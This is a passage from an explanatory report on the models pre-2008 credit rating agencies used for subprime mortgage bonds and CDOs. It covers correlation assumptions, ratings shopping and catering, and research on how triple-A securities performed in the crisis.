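S&P made a larger change in July 2006, when it began to require 40% more loss protection for investment-grade subprime bonds. For example, a bond that had needed a 5% cushion against losses now needed 7%. Moody's told the Senate Banking Committee that its own requirements had risen by about 30% between 2003 and 2006. The two companies used different formulas, but both had found that their earlier cushions were too thin by similar amounts. The Senate report found that neither company ran the bonds it had already rated through its revised model, although many of those bonds contained the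 same kinds of loans.

Raiter believes the larger data set would have made the worst deals unprofitable as early as 2005, but he had fought for that project and lost, and nobody can now test the claim. Stein's experience at Moody's suggests a limit to what more data could have done. He said that in his group's later experiments, even data that included the crisis years did not produce large enough losses in the tail without further adjustment. More loans could have corrected S&P's estimates of how risky a particular product was relative to others, which is the flaw Raiter's team had found, but S&P could not have learned from them how often house prices fall nationwide.

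### Fitch and the 75 regions

Fitch published a detailed account of its model for "A" quality loans, which are loans to borrowers with good credit. The account shows how the company reasoned, though its subprime ratings may have used other numbers. In *Fitch Residential Mortgage-Backed Securities Criteria* (Douglass, Pereira and colleagues, 1998), Fitch started with a table of default probabilities by credit score and LTV. It adjusted each loan's probability for the regional economic forecast, then multiplied it by a stress factor for each grade. Stronger loans had larger factors, because a recession multiplies a small risk more than a large one.

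| Borrower | Expected case | Triple-A stress | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 780, LTV 60% | 0.24% default | 3.34% default | 13.6 |
| Score 700, LTV 80% | 0.91% | 9.21% | 10.2 |
| Score 600, LTV 95% | 13.25% | 73.56% | 5.6 |

Fitch described its triple-A case as a severe national depression, but it estimated the effects from the worst regional slumps in recent memory. It took the stress factors from foreclosure rates in 75 American regions, drawing a trend line through the results and picking the point that only 0.1% of pools should exceed. Fitch had to extrapolate that point because 75 regions are too few to observe a one-in-a-thousand outcome. It modeled the AA case, one letter grade lower, on Los Angeles in the 1990s. An earlier version of the criteria had used the Texas recession of the 1980s.

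Fitch treated house prices more cautiously than S&P did. It assumed a steeper fall in the stress case where local prices were above their long-term trend, and added no undue stress where they were well below it. In a boom, rising prices could therefore make a pool look safer in S&P's model but would make it look riskier in Fitch's.

### What they shared and where they differed

| | Moody's | S&P | Fitch (1998, prime loans) |
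|---|---|---|---|
| Grade measures | Expected loss | Probability of default | Probability of default |
| Main inputs | LTV, credit score, debt-to-income, occupancy, documentation, lender | Credit score and other fields, from a tape with at least 85 per loan | Credit score, LTV, region |
| Historical data | Mortgage industry, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, insurers, own rated pools; later 500,000 loans | 250,000, then 650,000 loans | Past loans with reconstructed credit scores; 75 regions' foreclosures |
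| House prices | Local projections; in M3, about 4% growth a year on average | Metropolitan price index, used in both directions | Regional forecasts, harsher where prices were above trend |

The models could disagree about the same loan. Raising LTV by ten percentage points increased Moody's expected loss by 60% to 70% in the two hypothetical pools. In Fitch's table, the chance of default for a borrower with a credit score of 680 more than doubles, from 1.2% at 80% LTV to 2.5% at 90%. The comparison is rough because Moody's figures describe losses on whole pools and Fitch's describe defaults on single loans, but it is enough to show that the agencies were not running copies of one program.

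In all the agencies' models, a given field moved the estimated risk in the same direction, so a false entry pushed all the estimates the same way. None of the agencies had loan records from a national collapse in house prices, so each scaled up losses from milder episodes. Moody's multiplied its worst simulated case by a factor its analysts thought reasonable, and Fitch extrapolated beyond its regional data. S&P later recalibrated its criteria with stresses that included the Great Depression. According to American Banker's *S&P Releases Refined Methodology*, the resulting triple-A cushion for a typical prime pool was 7.5%, significantly higher than under its earlier criteria.

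### Ratings built on ratings

A CDO raised a new modelling problem because it held bonds rather than loans. According to the Commission's staff, Moody's analysts started with the rating and type of each bond in the pool. The rating determined both the bond's default rate and how much investors would recover after a default, and the remaining input was the correlation between defaults. The analysts did not re-examine the borrowers, so if a false loan tape or an optimistic price forecast had given a mortgage bond too high a rating, that error carried over into the CDO model.

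Griffin and Tang report in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* that an agency typically marked down a bond that only a rival had rated, but accepted its own earlier ratings without adjustment. The markdown protected against a rival's leniency, but not against the agency's own mistakes or mistakes it shared with its rivals.

The Commission's staff illustrate the effect of correlation with a CDO that holds two $1 bonds. Each bond has a 0.5 probability of default and pays nothing if it defaults. The CDO issues a senior and a junior tranche of $1 each. The senior tranche fails only if both bonds default, and the junior tranche fails if either does. If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche fails with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the junior tranche with probability 0.75, so the senior tranche is safer than either bond. If the bonds always default together,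 both tranches fail with probability 0.5, so neither is safer than the bonds.

Real cases lie in between. If each bond defaults with probability p and the correlation between the defaults is r, the probability that both default is

p² + r × p × (1 − p).

Lower default rates, closer to those of investment-grade bonds, make correlation matter far more:

| Chance that each bond defaults | Independent | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.8 | Always together |
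|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 35% | 45% | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 4.6% | 8.2% | 10% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 2.15% | 4.05% | 5% |

With 50% bonds, perfect correlation doubles the senior tranche's risk. With 5% bonds it multiplies the risk by twenty.

Richard Gugliada, the former head of S&P's CDO group, told Senate investigators that S&P set the likelihood of correlated default at 30 in 100 for corporate bonds and 40 in 100 for mortgage securities. He said the crisis showed that the mortgage figure should have been 80 or 90. The table's correlations are simpler than the ones in S&P's software, but they give an idea of how much the error mattered. For two bonds with a 5% default rate, a correlation of 0.8 instead of 0.4 nearly doubles the chance that the senior tranche fails. If the bonds' own ratings were also wrong and the true default rate was 10%, the chance almost quadruples, from 2.15% to 8.2%.

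Moody's took a different approach but had a similar weakness. Its CDO model gave each pool a diversity score, which measured how varied its assets were. Gary Witt, a former managing director there, told the investigators that this made sense when CDOs mixed credit card debt with aircraft leases. By 2004 most CDOs held mainly mortgage securities, so the score had little variety to measure. Witt worked on a revision on evenings and weekends, and Moody's adopted part of it in June 2005. He said that at the time he had not thought the ratings were wrong, only that Moody's was spending too little to get them right.

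*The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) examined 534 CDOs from 2005 to 2007 that two bond insurers, MBIA and Ambac, had insured. On average, 70% of their securities were mortgage or home equity bonds, and another 19% were pieces of other CDOs tied to housing. About three-quarters of the underlying mortgages dated from 2005 and 2006. Insured CDOs may not be typical of all CDOs, but pools like these held bonds that would all fail at the same time for the same reason.

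### Building a pool to fit the model

Moody's and S&P published much of their criteria, partly so that investors could understand the ratings, but arrangers could also use the criteria to design bonds. According to American Banker, S&P's manual for issuers included its file format and a program for checking loan files before submission. Lenders also began to use S&P's LEVELS software. Inside Mortgage Finance's *LEVELS Market Reach Expands* reports that LEVELS gave a loan a credit grade, while most underwriting software gave only an accept or a reject. A lender could therefore learn a loan's LEVELS grade before any arranger had bought it.

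Fitch's 1998 table shows how an arranger could exploit a published rule. In the expected case, a borrower with a score of 600 and a 60% LTV has a 1.2% chance of default, and so does a borrower with a score of 680 and an 80% LTV. If an arranger has reason to think that one of these groups does worse than the table allows, and its loans pay more interest, the arranger can fill the pool with them without raising the default forecast. The loss on each default would still differ between the groups, and Fitch's severity model would capture some of that difference. But any model rates some loans as equal that the market prices differently, and the arranger earns money by finding them.

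CDOs gave arrangers even more room for this, since the main inputs were a few letter grades and correlations. Griffin and Tang report that agencies sorted a CDO's assets by sector and then applied fixed correlations within and between sectors. As long as the correlation depended only on the sector, an arranger could buy mortgage bonds from a single year without the concentration raising the risk calculated by the model. Benmelech and Dlugosz point out that issuers built their CDOs with the agencies' models, so a mistake in a model affected every deal that used it.

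It is harder to establish how many deals arrangers built to barely pass the agencies' models. Benmelech and Dlugosz note that issuers of all kinds of structured bonds typically made 70% to 85% of each deal triple-A. They attribute much of this uniformity to demand from investors who wanted little besides triple-A bonds, which could produce the same pattern even if arrangers did no fine-tuning.

Griffin and Tang measured more directly how little room there was, using data from one of the three agencies. A triple-A tranche passed that agency's test if its break-even rate was at least as high as its scenario default rate. The break-even rate was the level of defaults the tranche could survive. The scenario default rate was the level that defaults in the pool should exceed only as often as triple-A corporate bonds default. The agency's surveillance team, which monitored deals after their sale,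 recalculated the scenario rate with the same model, usually within six months. Its figures averaged 1.6 percentage points above the ratings team's 32.5%. With the new figures, 19.7% of the CDOs had at least one triple-A tranche that failed the test.

A deal with plenty of slack would not fail after a revision of 1.6 points, so many of these deals must have been close to the triple-A cutoff. But 1.6 points is an average, and some revisions were larger. Griffin and Tang also found in other work that the agency sometimes granted triple-A beyond what its model supported, so some of these tranches may never have passed. Their figure suggests that thin margins were common, but it does not show how many deals arrangers had tuned to the model.

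Arrangers also did not always know which rule to tune to. In October 2006 a banker at Morgan Stanley complained to Moody's that nobody had told his firm about a change in method it was expected to follow. Early in 2007 the investment firm BlackRock asked the agencies how to see inside the "black box" that set the cushions. Publication sometimes helped outsiders find mistakes. In March 2006 a manager at Aladdin Capital wrote to S&P about an odd result in its newest CDO model, which gave two companies in the same region a correlation of 5% if they were in different local industries but zero if they were in the same one. S&P's staff had already noticed the error and decided to correct it in the next criteria update.

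## What was a second or third matching rating worth?

An investor in 2006 who saw a triple-A from both Moody's and S&P had reason to feel safer than one who saw a triple-A from Moody's alone. The value of the second rating depended on whether both agencies could make the same mistake and on how the arranger had obtained it.

### Two approvals, one mistake

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one mortgage pool in ten is unsound, meaning that its senior tranche does not deserve a triple-A. Each agency approves all the sound pools and 20% of the unsound ones. Out of 10,000 pools, one agency approves 9,000 sound ones and 200 unsound ones. The chance that an approved pool is unsound is therefore 200 ÷ 9,200, or 2.2%, down from 10% before any rating.

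If a second agency makes its mistakes independently, it approves 20% of those 200 bad pools, which leaves 40. A pool with two approvals then has a 40 ÷ 9,040 = 0.44% chance of being unsound, and a pool with three has a chance of 8 ÷ 9,008, or 0.09%. After n approvals the chance is

0.1 × 0.2ⁿ ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2ⁿ).

Now suppose that 150 of the 1,000 unsound pools have false loan data that fools every agency, since none of them checks it. Each agency still approves 200 unsound pools, so 50 come from the other 850, an error rate of 5.9%. A second agency approves the same 150 pools and about three of the first agency's 50. That leaves about 153 unsound pools with two approvals, and a third agency reduces the number only to a little over 150.

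| Approvals | Independent errors | False data in 15% of unsound pools |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Two | 0.44% | 1.67% |
| Three | 0.09% | 1.64% |

A second approval removes four-fifths of the remaining risk if the agencies' errors are independent, but only about a quarter if the agencies rely on the same false data. In the second case, further approvals barely reduce the risk, because even a hundred agencies would still approve the 150 pools with false data.

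Statisticians summarize this kind of overlap as an effective number of raters. Suppose n agencies each estimate the cushion a bond needs, each estimate has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average estimate is

(σ² ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If the errors were independent, the average of m estimates would have a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent agencies that would do as well as the n overlapping ones:

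m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As ρ rises from 0 to 1, m falls from n to 1. In the example with false data, each agency approves 20% of the unsound pools and any two both approve 15.3%, so ρ is (0.153 − 0.2²) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8), or about 0.71. Two agencies are then worth 1.17 independent ones and three are worth 1.24. The formula is for averages of estimates, so it is only approximate for yes-or-no approvals. In the example, three approvals reduce the risk as much as 1.18 independent approvals would.

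An investor would have needed to know ρ to use this formula, but could not have worked it out from the ratings. The table below shows how two agencies would rate 10,000 pools in three scenarios.

| | Both approve | They disagree | Both reject | Unsound pools among those both approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unsound pools, independent 20% error rates | 9,040 | 320 | 640 | 40 |
| 1,000 unsound pools, 150 with false data | 9,153 | 94 | 753 | 153 |
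| 850 unsound pools, independent 5.9% error rates | 9,153 | 94 | 753 | 3 |

The bottom two rows contain exactly the same ratings. In one, the agencies are careful and independent, and a pool with two approvals has a 0.03% chance of being unsound. In the other, that chance is about fifty times higher. The ratings match because a pool with false data that misleads every agency gets the same ratings as a sound pool. Adding more agencies would not show which case applies, so someone would have to check the loans or wait for the defaults.

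High agreement between real agencies is therefore weak evidence about their quality. Benmelech and Dlugosz converted ratings into numbers and found that each pair of agencies had a correlation between 0.96 and 0.98. Three excellent, independent agencies would also have produced correlations that high.

### Shopping and catering

Two agencies can also publish the same grade because of how the arranger bought it. In ratings shopping, the arranger asks several agencies for preliminary opinions and pays to publish only the favourable ones. This can happen even if every agency is honest. In ratings catering, a stricter agency raises its rating to match a more lenient rival's, because it would otherwise lose the fee.

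Bankers could shop for ratings and press agencies to match each other. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, explain that an arranger could drop an agency for a small fee, and the public would never see that agency's opinion. S&P did not discuss its assumptions with Moody's, but a banker could tell one agency what the other was likely to do. Gary Witt, a former Moody's managing director, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that underwriters were willing to threaten to drop an agency to gain leverage. Eric Kolchinsky, another former Moody's manager, told the Commission that he had been able to refuse just one particularly questionable CDO, and that the banker then brought in another agency and got the two triple-A ratings he wanted.

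The invented pools show how much damage each practice can do, even when the loan data are accurate and the agencies' first opinions are independent. Suppose an arranger asks three agencies and needs two approvals. An unsound pool gets at least two approvals 10.4% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³), compared with 4% if the arranger must commit to two agencies in advance. For catering, suppose instead that the arranger asks only two agencies and that the stricter one sometimes gives way when they disagree.

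| How the two approvals came about | Chance that the pool is unsound |
|---|---|
| Two agencies chosen in advance, independent errors | 0.44% |
| Shopping: three agencies asked, two approvals published | 1.14% |
| Catering: the stricter agency gives way half the time | 2.2% |
| Catering: the stricter agency always gives way | 3.8% |

If the stricter agency gives way half the time, two approvals are worth as much as one from an agency that judges independently. If it always gives way, they are worth less, because the arranger has to persuade only the more lenient of the two.

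Disclosure can also expose shopping in a way that it can't expose catering. An investor who knew that the arranger had asked three agencies for ratings and published two could guess why the third was missing. For this reason, economists who model shopping have argued that it does no harm if the public can see which agencies the arranger approached. Under catering, no rating is missing, because the stricter agency has agreed to the rating too.

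### Whose opinions reached investors

In practice, two matching ratings usually came from Moody's and S&P. The following shares of all rated bonds are calculated from the counts in Benmelech and Dlugosz's data on bonds inside insured CDOs, most of them mortgage bonds. The shares add up to more than 100% because one bond can have several ratings.

| Year of issue | S&P | Moody's | Fitch | Only S&P and Moody's |
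|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2004 | 92% | 84% | 58% | 33% |
| 2004 | 95% | 83% | 43% | 47% |
| 2005 | 94% | 85% | 41% | 51% |
| 2006 | 95% | 94% | 35% | 63% |
| 2007 | 96% | 96% | 30% | 68% |

CDO managers chose to buy these bonds, so the shares may not hold for the whole market. The S&P figures are close to the 92% share that Frank Raiter remembered. CDOs were similar. Griffin and colleagues collected triple-A tranches from 2,790 CDOs, worth $1.8 trillion. By value, 85% had ratings from both Moody's and S&P, and 37% had a Fitch rating as well.

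Fitch's shrinking share would be evidence of shopping if Fitch had been the strictest agency. In Benmelech and Dlugosz's data, when two agencies published ratings on the same bond, Fitch's grades were on average no lower than S&P's and about a third of a notch higher than Moody's (a notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from AA+ to AA). But published ratings cannot settle the question, because they leave out the strict opinions that arrangers heard and dropped. Fitch's share may also have shrunk because of investors' preferences. Claire Hill's *Why Did Rating Agencies Do Such a Bad Job Rating Subprime Securities?* (2010) reports from interviews with structured finance lawyers and bankers that investors often wanted two ratings and, for some kinds of bonds, insisted that one come from a particular agency, often S&P. When S&P was required, Fitch had to compete with Moody's for the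 second rating.

Hill also describes a case in which a strict opinion did become public. In August 2006 Moody's gave a triple-A to the first constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO), a bundle of leveraged bets on companies' creditworthiness that together paid investors far more than other triple-A bonds. S&P also rated it triple-A. About two weeks later Fitch, which nobody had hired to rate it, said that its own models put such bonds barely within investment grade. The product sold very well anyway. Moody's later found a coding error that might have raised its rating by up to four notches. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) cites newspaper reports that S&P also admitted to computer errors on five CPDOs. CPDOs held no mortgages, and one product is little evidence of how often this happened, but here investors gave two matching triple-A ratings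 more weight than a public dissent that was closer to the truth.

There is also an example of shopping outside housing, in CDOs of corporate debt. S&P's model for these CDOs assumed no correlation between companies in different industries, so S&P often required thinner cushions than its rivals did. In December 2005 S&P updated its criteria and put 35 tranches from 18 deals on a watch list. Fourteen of those deals had ratings only from S&P. Mark Adelson, an analyst at the investment bank Nomura, thought shopping probably explained the missing second ratings.

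### Did bonds with two ratings do better?

If shopping was common and the agencies were honest, bonds with one rating should have done worse than bonds with two, because a second agency may have turned down a bond with only one triple-A. Investors seem to have reasoned this way. Griffin and colleagues found that they demanded 0.04 to 0.05 percentage points more interest on triple-A CDO tranches that only one of Moody's and S&P had rated. On a CDO with an average triple-A portion of $547 million and a life of about seven years, avoiding an extra 0.04 points saved the arranger roughly $1.5 million, while a rating for a deal of that size cost about $500,000. Arrangers therefore had good reason to buy a second triple-A even if it contained no new information.

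The evidence on later performance conflicts. Benmelech and Dlugosz checked which of about 28,000 rated bonds that the insured CDOs had bought were downgraded by January 2008. Among bonds of the same type and year of issue, those with a single rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to have been downgraded than those with three. About 18% of all the bonds had been downgraded by then, so the difference is large. Bonds that only S&P had rated did worst. Among bonds that started out as triple-A, those with a single rating were 13.8 points more likely to have been downgraded in one version of the analysis and 7.7 points more likely in another, where the difference was not statistically significant.

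Benmelech and Dlugosz's finding that bonds with one rating were more likely to be downgraded depends heavily on the adjustment for bond type and year. Before adjustment, 12.8% of bonds with one rating were downgraded, against 16.2% with two and 21.8% with three. About two-thirds of the single-rated bonds dated from 2004 and 2005, before the worst lending, so some adjustment is clearly necessary. But the adjustment reverses the raw pattern, and that reversal is reliable only if the adjustment captures everything else that differed between the groups. Benmelech and Dlugosz also point out that more than 80% of their bonds had two or three ratings, which limits how much of the collapse ratings shopping could explain.

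Griffin and colleagues found the opposite for the CDOs themselves. CDOs rated by only one of Moody's and S&P were less likely than CDOs rated by both to have declared an event of default, a formal notice that a deal has broken one of its payment or coverage conditions. Their odds were a little over a third as high, after adjusting for type, year and the interest rate investors had demanded. CDOs that S&P rated without Moody's also had about half the odds of a worse S&P downgrade by June 2010. CDOs that Moody's rated without S&P showed no clear difference in Moody's downgrades after adjusting for the interest rate.

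| | Benmelech and Dlugosz | Griffin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they followed | Bonds that CDOs had bought, mostly mortgage bonds | Triple-A tranches of the CDOs |
| Sample | About 28,000 rated bonds from 534 insured CDOs | 2,790 CDOs issued 1997–2007 |
| Followed until | January 2008 | June 2010 for downgrades |
| Result for a single rating | 6.1 points more likely to be downgraded | About a third of the odds of an event of default |

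Both studies can be right because they examined different securities. Only 35 of the rated bonds in Benmelech and Dlugosz's sample were single-rated CDO tranches, so we can learn almost nothing about CDOs from their result. They also stopped counting downgrades before most of them happened. Griffin and colleagues tried to rule out another explanation, that the difference came from mixing mortgage CDOs with other kinds. They repeated their analysis on CDOs of asset-backed bonds alone and got broadly the same result, though the difference in events of default was only marginally significant when they included the interest rate.

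A second rating seems to have carried some information about a mortgage bond but little or none about a CDO. But the CDO result does not show that the second rating made a deal worse. Only 11% of the triple-A tranches had a single rating, and the buyers of those deals may have been experts who did their own analysis. Griffin and colleagues suggest that arrangers may have sought two ratings for their marginal deals, or aimed dual-rated deals at less sophisticated investors. The gap also appeared mostly in the last years of the boom. Among CDOs issued up to 2005, those with two ratings had events of default about as often as the others, or slightly less often.

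### Adjusting toward the rival

Knowing what rating each agency would have given on its own would help show whether the agencies catered. Economists could approximate those ratings for CDOs because the agencies' monitoring reports contain the main inputs to their models.

Griffin and Tang first studied a single agency, which their later work identifies as S&P. For 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, they compared the triple-A tranche that the agency's model supported with the one that the agency approved. The approved tranche was larger in 84% of deals, and on average by 12.1 percentage points of the deal. The adjustments were largest in the fifth of CDOs with the smallest triple-A tranches according to the model, where the model supported 42.6% of the deal and the agency approved 69.4%. In the fifth with the largest, the agency approved about 85%, with almost no adjustment.

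An adjustment can be justified, since an analyst may know something that the model leaves out, such as that the CDO has an experienced manager. Griffin and Tang tested for this and found that neither the manager's experience nor extra protection, such as insurance, explained the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also had more downgrades later. Griffin and Tang found a second departure from the published method. For more than nine in ten CDOs issued before April 2007, the triple-A tranche met only the agency's default standard for AA. By their estimate, if the agency had followed both its model and its standard, the average triple-A tranche would have been rated BBB. These figures come from an early draft of the study.

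One agency's data cannot show why it made the adjustments, so Griffin and colleagues assembled a sample of 716 CDOs for which they had inputs from both Moody's and S&P. The agencies' estimates of the chance that a CDO's assets would default differed by 30% on average, and their correlation assumptions by 57%. When they ran both sets of assumptions through one model, the resulting triple-A tranches differed in size by an average of 6 percentage points of the deal. Yet in the wider sample of CDOs, 96% of the triple-A money rated by both agencies carried a triple-A from each.

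The agencies' model results for CDOs thus differed more than their published ratings did. Griffin and colleagues found that each agency adjusted its results toward its rival's. When Moody's model supported a triple-A tranche 10 points larger than S&P's did, S&P made an upward adjustment about 7 points larger than it otherwise would have. In the reverse case, Moody's adjusted by about 3.5 points.

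Catering also predicts that an agency will adjust toward a more lenient rival but not toward a stricter one, since it has no commercial reason to. Moody's fits this prediction when the comparison is limited to the assumptions about the CDO's assets. S&P does not, because its adjustments followed Moody's in both directions. Griffin and colleagues think that arrangers often designed deals to fit Moody's model. Suppose Moody's model allows 80% of a deal to be rated triple-A and S&P's allows 85%. If the arranger issues 80% as triple-A, S&P appears to have adjusted down by 5 points, although it only approved the size it was shown. Actual tranche sizes differed from Moody's model by an average of 6.5 points and from S&P's by 8.4.

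S&P might instead have had legitimate information outside its model that happened to bring it nearer to Moody's. If so, deals with large adjustments should have done no worse than others. But for S&P, an adjustment one standard deviation larger went with 93% higher odds of a worse downgrade, and for Moody's, with 32% to 42% higher odds. S&P also tended to downgrade a deal further than Moody's did when it had originally thought the assets riskier than Moody's had. This is good evidence that the adjustments did not reflect better information. However, the agencies decide their own downgrades, so an agency that went back to its model in 2008 would produce the same pattern even if some of its adjustments had been sensible.

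S&P's adjustments were no larger on deals it rated together with Moody's than on deals it rated alone, which is some evidence against the idea that S&P was matching a rival. Griffin and colleagues reply that catering could occur in both cases, and a banker can indeed threaten to go elsewhere without ever doing so. The finding also fits a simpler explanation, that S&P gave arrangers the tranche size they asked for and they asked for much the same size every time. Either way, a triple-A from S&P alongside one from Moody's did not mean that S&P's own model supported the rating.

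Investors could not see either agency's adjustments, and the interest they demanded on triple-A tranches had no measurable relation to those adjustments. They did pay more for tranches with two ratings.

Later research on collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), which are CDOs backed by loans to companies, found hints of both catering and shopping at different times. *Security design and credit rating risk in the CLO market* (Vink, Nawas and van Breemen, 2019) examined 8,931 CLO tranches sold between November 1996 and May 2013. Before 2007, tranches of more complex deals were more likely to have two ratings, which Vink, Nawas and van Breemen take as a sign of catering. After 2007, they were more likely to have only one, usually from Moody's, which looks more like shopping. The evidence is indirect, because the number of ratings on a deal does not show how the agencies arrived at them, and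 buyers of a complicated deal might also want a second opinion. But CLO investors, unlike the CDO investors in the earlier study, did not accept lower interest for a second rating.

### Why were corporate bonds rated better?

Hill objects to accounts that rest mainly on who pays for ratings. Companies also pay for the ratings on their own bonds, yet the triple-A share of investment-grade corporate debt fell from 25% in 1979 to 6.2% in 2001, and the number of American companies with the top rating fell from 58 to nine. She asks why agencies that were selling high grades would not have sold them to companies too. She adds that S&P had little need to please the arranger where investors insisted on an S&P rating, and that investors would soon stop valuing ratings from an agency known for selling high grades.

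Corporate triple-A ratings became rarer partly because many companies preferred to borrow more and accept a lower rating, since debt can raise the return to shareholders. A better test is how well the ratings held up. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that Moody's downgraded 30% of the corporate bonds it rated in 2002, the worst year in their data, but by only 1.8 notches on average. Its downgrades of structured bonds averaged 4.7 notches in 2007 and 5.6 in the first nine months of 2008. The comparison is not quite fair, since the recession of the early 2000s was much milder than the housing collapse, and their data end just as the crisis was spreading to other companies. Still, the agencies' corporate ratings had come through several earlier recessions without downgrades on that scale.

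So the fee alone cannot explain the mortgage ratings. But it may influence corporate bond ratings less than mortgage bond ratings. A company has goals other than a high rating, whereas an arranger creates a mortgage bond in order to have it rated triple-A. Outsiders also study companies closely. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2012), in an earlier draft of *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, cite research showing that when a company loses one of the stock analysts who follow it, its credit rating rises by about half a notch. If that is right, outside scrutiny helps prevent inflated corporate ratings, and almost nobody outside the deal was analysing a CDO.

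The workload also grew much faster for structured products than for corporate bonds. According to Benmelech and Dlugosz, the number of new structured tranches rated by Moody's rose from 9,353 in 2000 to 47,055 in 2006, while the number of corporate bonds with a Moody's rating rose from 11,867 to 12,727. Hill quotes a press account in which an analyst remembered rating a $1 billion structured deal in 90 minutes. That is one person's recollection, but 90 minutes leaves little time to question the arranger's data or the rival agency's view.

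Commercial pressure also affected corporate ratings. Griffin and colleagues cite a study by Becker and Milbourn, who found that Moody's and S&P's corporate ratings became less accurate as Fitch gained market share. They also cite a study that found some ratings shopping for corporate bonds near the boundary of investment grade. The pressure seems to have been present in both markets, but to have had less effect where others could check a rating more easily.

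CLOs had the same kind of fees and tranches as other CDOs, but their assets were company loans. In Griffin and colleagues' data, a CLO's odds of an event of default were less than a tenth of those of a CDO backed by mortgage and other asset-backed bonds. The quality of the loans and the much milder fall in corporate credit would explain some of that difference. But if the fees and tranches had been enough to ruin the ratings, CLOs should have failed too.

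Hill's explanation is that the agencies "drank the Kool-Aid". They came to believe that a thin cushion could turn risky loans into safe bonds, and the fees gave them a reason to want to believe it. She does not think they knowingly sold false grades. Her account can explain why both agencies were wrong about house prices. It would also make a second triple-A worth little even without catering, because an agency that shares another's mistaken belief is a poor check on it. Her account is less able to explain the CDO adjustments, where the agencies' ratings departed from their own models in the direction of the competitor's view. Sincere analysts could have made some of those adjustments, but it is hard to see why sincere analysts at S&P would so often arrive at the triple-A size that Moody's model allowed.

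## How wrong were the ratings, and what made them wrong?

A downgrade is a change in an agency's opinion, and it can come while investors are still receiving every payment. Moody's calls a bond impaired when it has failed to pay investors in full or seems about to. Of the residential mortgage bonds (RMBS) from 2006 that Moody's had rated Aaa, it later downgraded about 80%, but just under 10% became impaired. Of the Aaa notes from that year's ABS CDOs, which held mainly mortgage bonds, Moody's downgraded more than 90%, and 80% became impaired.

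A mortgage bond can lose its triple-A rating without losing money because defaults use up its cushion first. If losses reduce that cushion from 20% to 8%, the bond has far less protection than a triple-A rating requires, but it may still pay in full.

### Why CDOs did so much worse

Suppose a CDO buys one tranche from each of many mortgage deals, and each tranche takes the losses between 5% and 8% of its pool. A quarter of the CDO's own notes rank below its triple-A notes. If every mortgage pool loses the same share of its value, the results are as follows.

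| Loss on every pool | Loss on mortgage triple-A (20% cushion) | Loss on the tranches the CDO bought | Loss on CDO triple-A (25% cushion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | none |
| 6% | none | 33% | 11% |
| 7% | none | 67% | 56% |
| 8% | none | all | all |
| 25% | 6.25% | all | all |

The CDO's triple-A notes go from no loss to total loss as the pools' losses rise from 5.75% to 8%. At 8%, the mortgage triple-A still has 12 points of cushion. Real pools did not all lose the same amount, but an impairment rate of 80% implies that most of them passed through a similarly narrow range together. A small error in the loss forecast could therefore ruin a triple-A CDO note and leave a triple-A mortgage bond unharmed.

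### Did the triple-A mortgage bonds really fail?

*Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) argues that triple-A mortgage bonds did better than their reputation suggests. It measures losses through 2013 on American residential mortgage-backed securities issued up to 2008 without a government-backed guarantee. Triple-A bonds lost 2.3% on average, and subprime triple-A bonds did particularly well. A small share of all the securities accounted for most of the losses.

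Mandel (2020) offers a different defence in *Credit Rating Agencies*. The paper, written for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, favours the issuer-pays model. Mandel combined Moody's and S&P's own performance reports and found that the higher the rating an RMBS or CDO received in 2006, the less often it defaulted over the next ten years. He argues that nobody can forecast how deep a downturn will be, so agencies can reasonably be expected to assess relative risk within a sector.

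But much of that ranking follows from the bonds' contracts. Within one deal, the junior tranche loses money before the senior tranche, so an agency that had never looked at the loans would still rank the tranches correctly. Comparing different deals is a better test. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2010), in *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom*, found that deals with thicker required cushions generally had more defaults among their loans. The ratings therefore contained some information about the loans.

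A triple-A rating was meant to indicate how much risk a bond carried, as well as how it ranked against other bonds. Mandel himself cites S&P's statement that a triple-A bond can withstand a downturn on the scale of the Great Depression. A loss of 2.3% is about 1,400 times Moody's five-year limit of 0.0016%, though the two numbers are not directly comparable, because an expected loss is an average over good and bad futures, and Ospina and Uhlig counted losses over more than five years. But if triple-A mortgage bonds lost 2.3% in a national housing slump and nothing otherwise, they would meet Moody's limit only if a slump came in fewer than one five-year period in 1,400, or about once in 7,000 years. American house prices had last fallen nationally in the 1930s, less than a century before the crisis.

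An average loss of 2.3% is small for a pension fund that holds the bond until it matures, but it would have used up all the capital a bank had to set aside for a triple-A mortgage bond, which was only 1.6% of the bond's value. The defence that losses were small also applies only to mortgage bonds, since 80% of the Aaa notes of the 2006 ABS CDOs became impaired.

### What analysts could have known

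The agencies say the fall in house prices surprised almost everyone. To find out how much of the risk was visible beforehand, Ashcraft and colleagues, two of them economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, collected data on 3,144 subprime and Alt-A deals from 2001 to 2007. These were nearly 90% of the deals issued and contained 12.1 million loans.

A model built after a crash can be made to predict that crash. To limit this problem, Ashcraft and colleagues divided the deals into 14 half-year groups and fitted a separate model for each, using only data from at least three months before the group began. For a deal from the first half of 2006, they used data up to September 2005. Each model was a logit, a standard formula for estimating probabilities. It estimated the probability that, a year after a loan was made, the borrower would be at least 90 days behind or the loan would already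 have ended in repossession or a loss. The inputs included the credit score, the combined loan-to-value ratio (CLTV), the documentation, state unemployment and the past year's growth in local house prices. In 2003, Moody's had listed the main loan variables among its own model's inputs.

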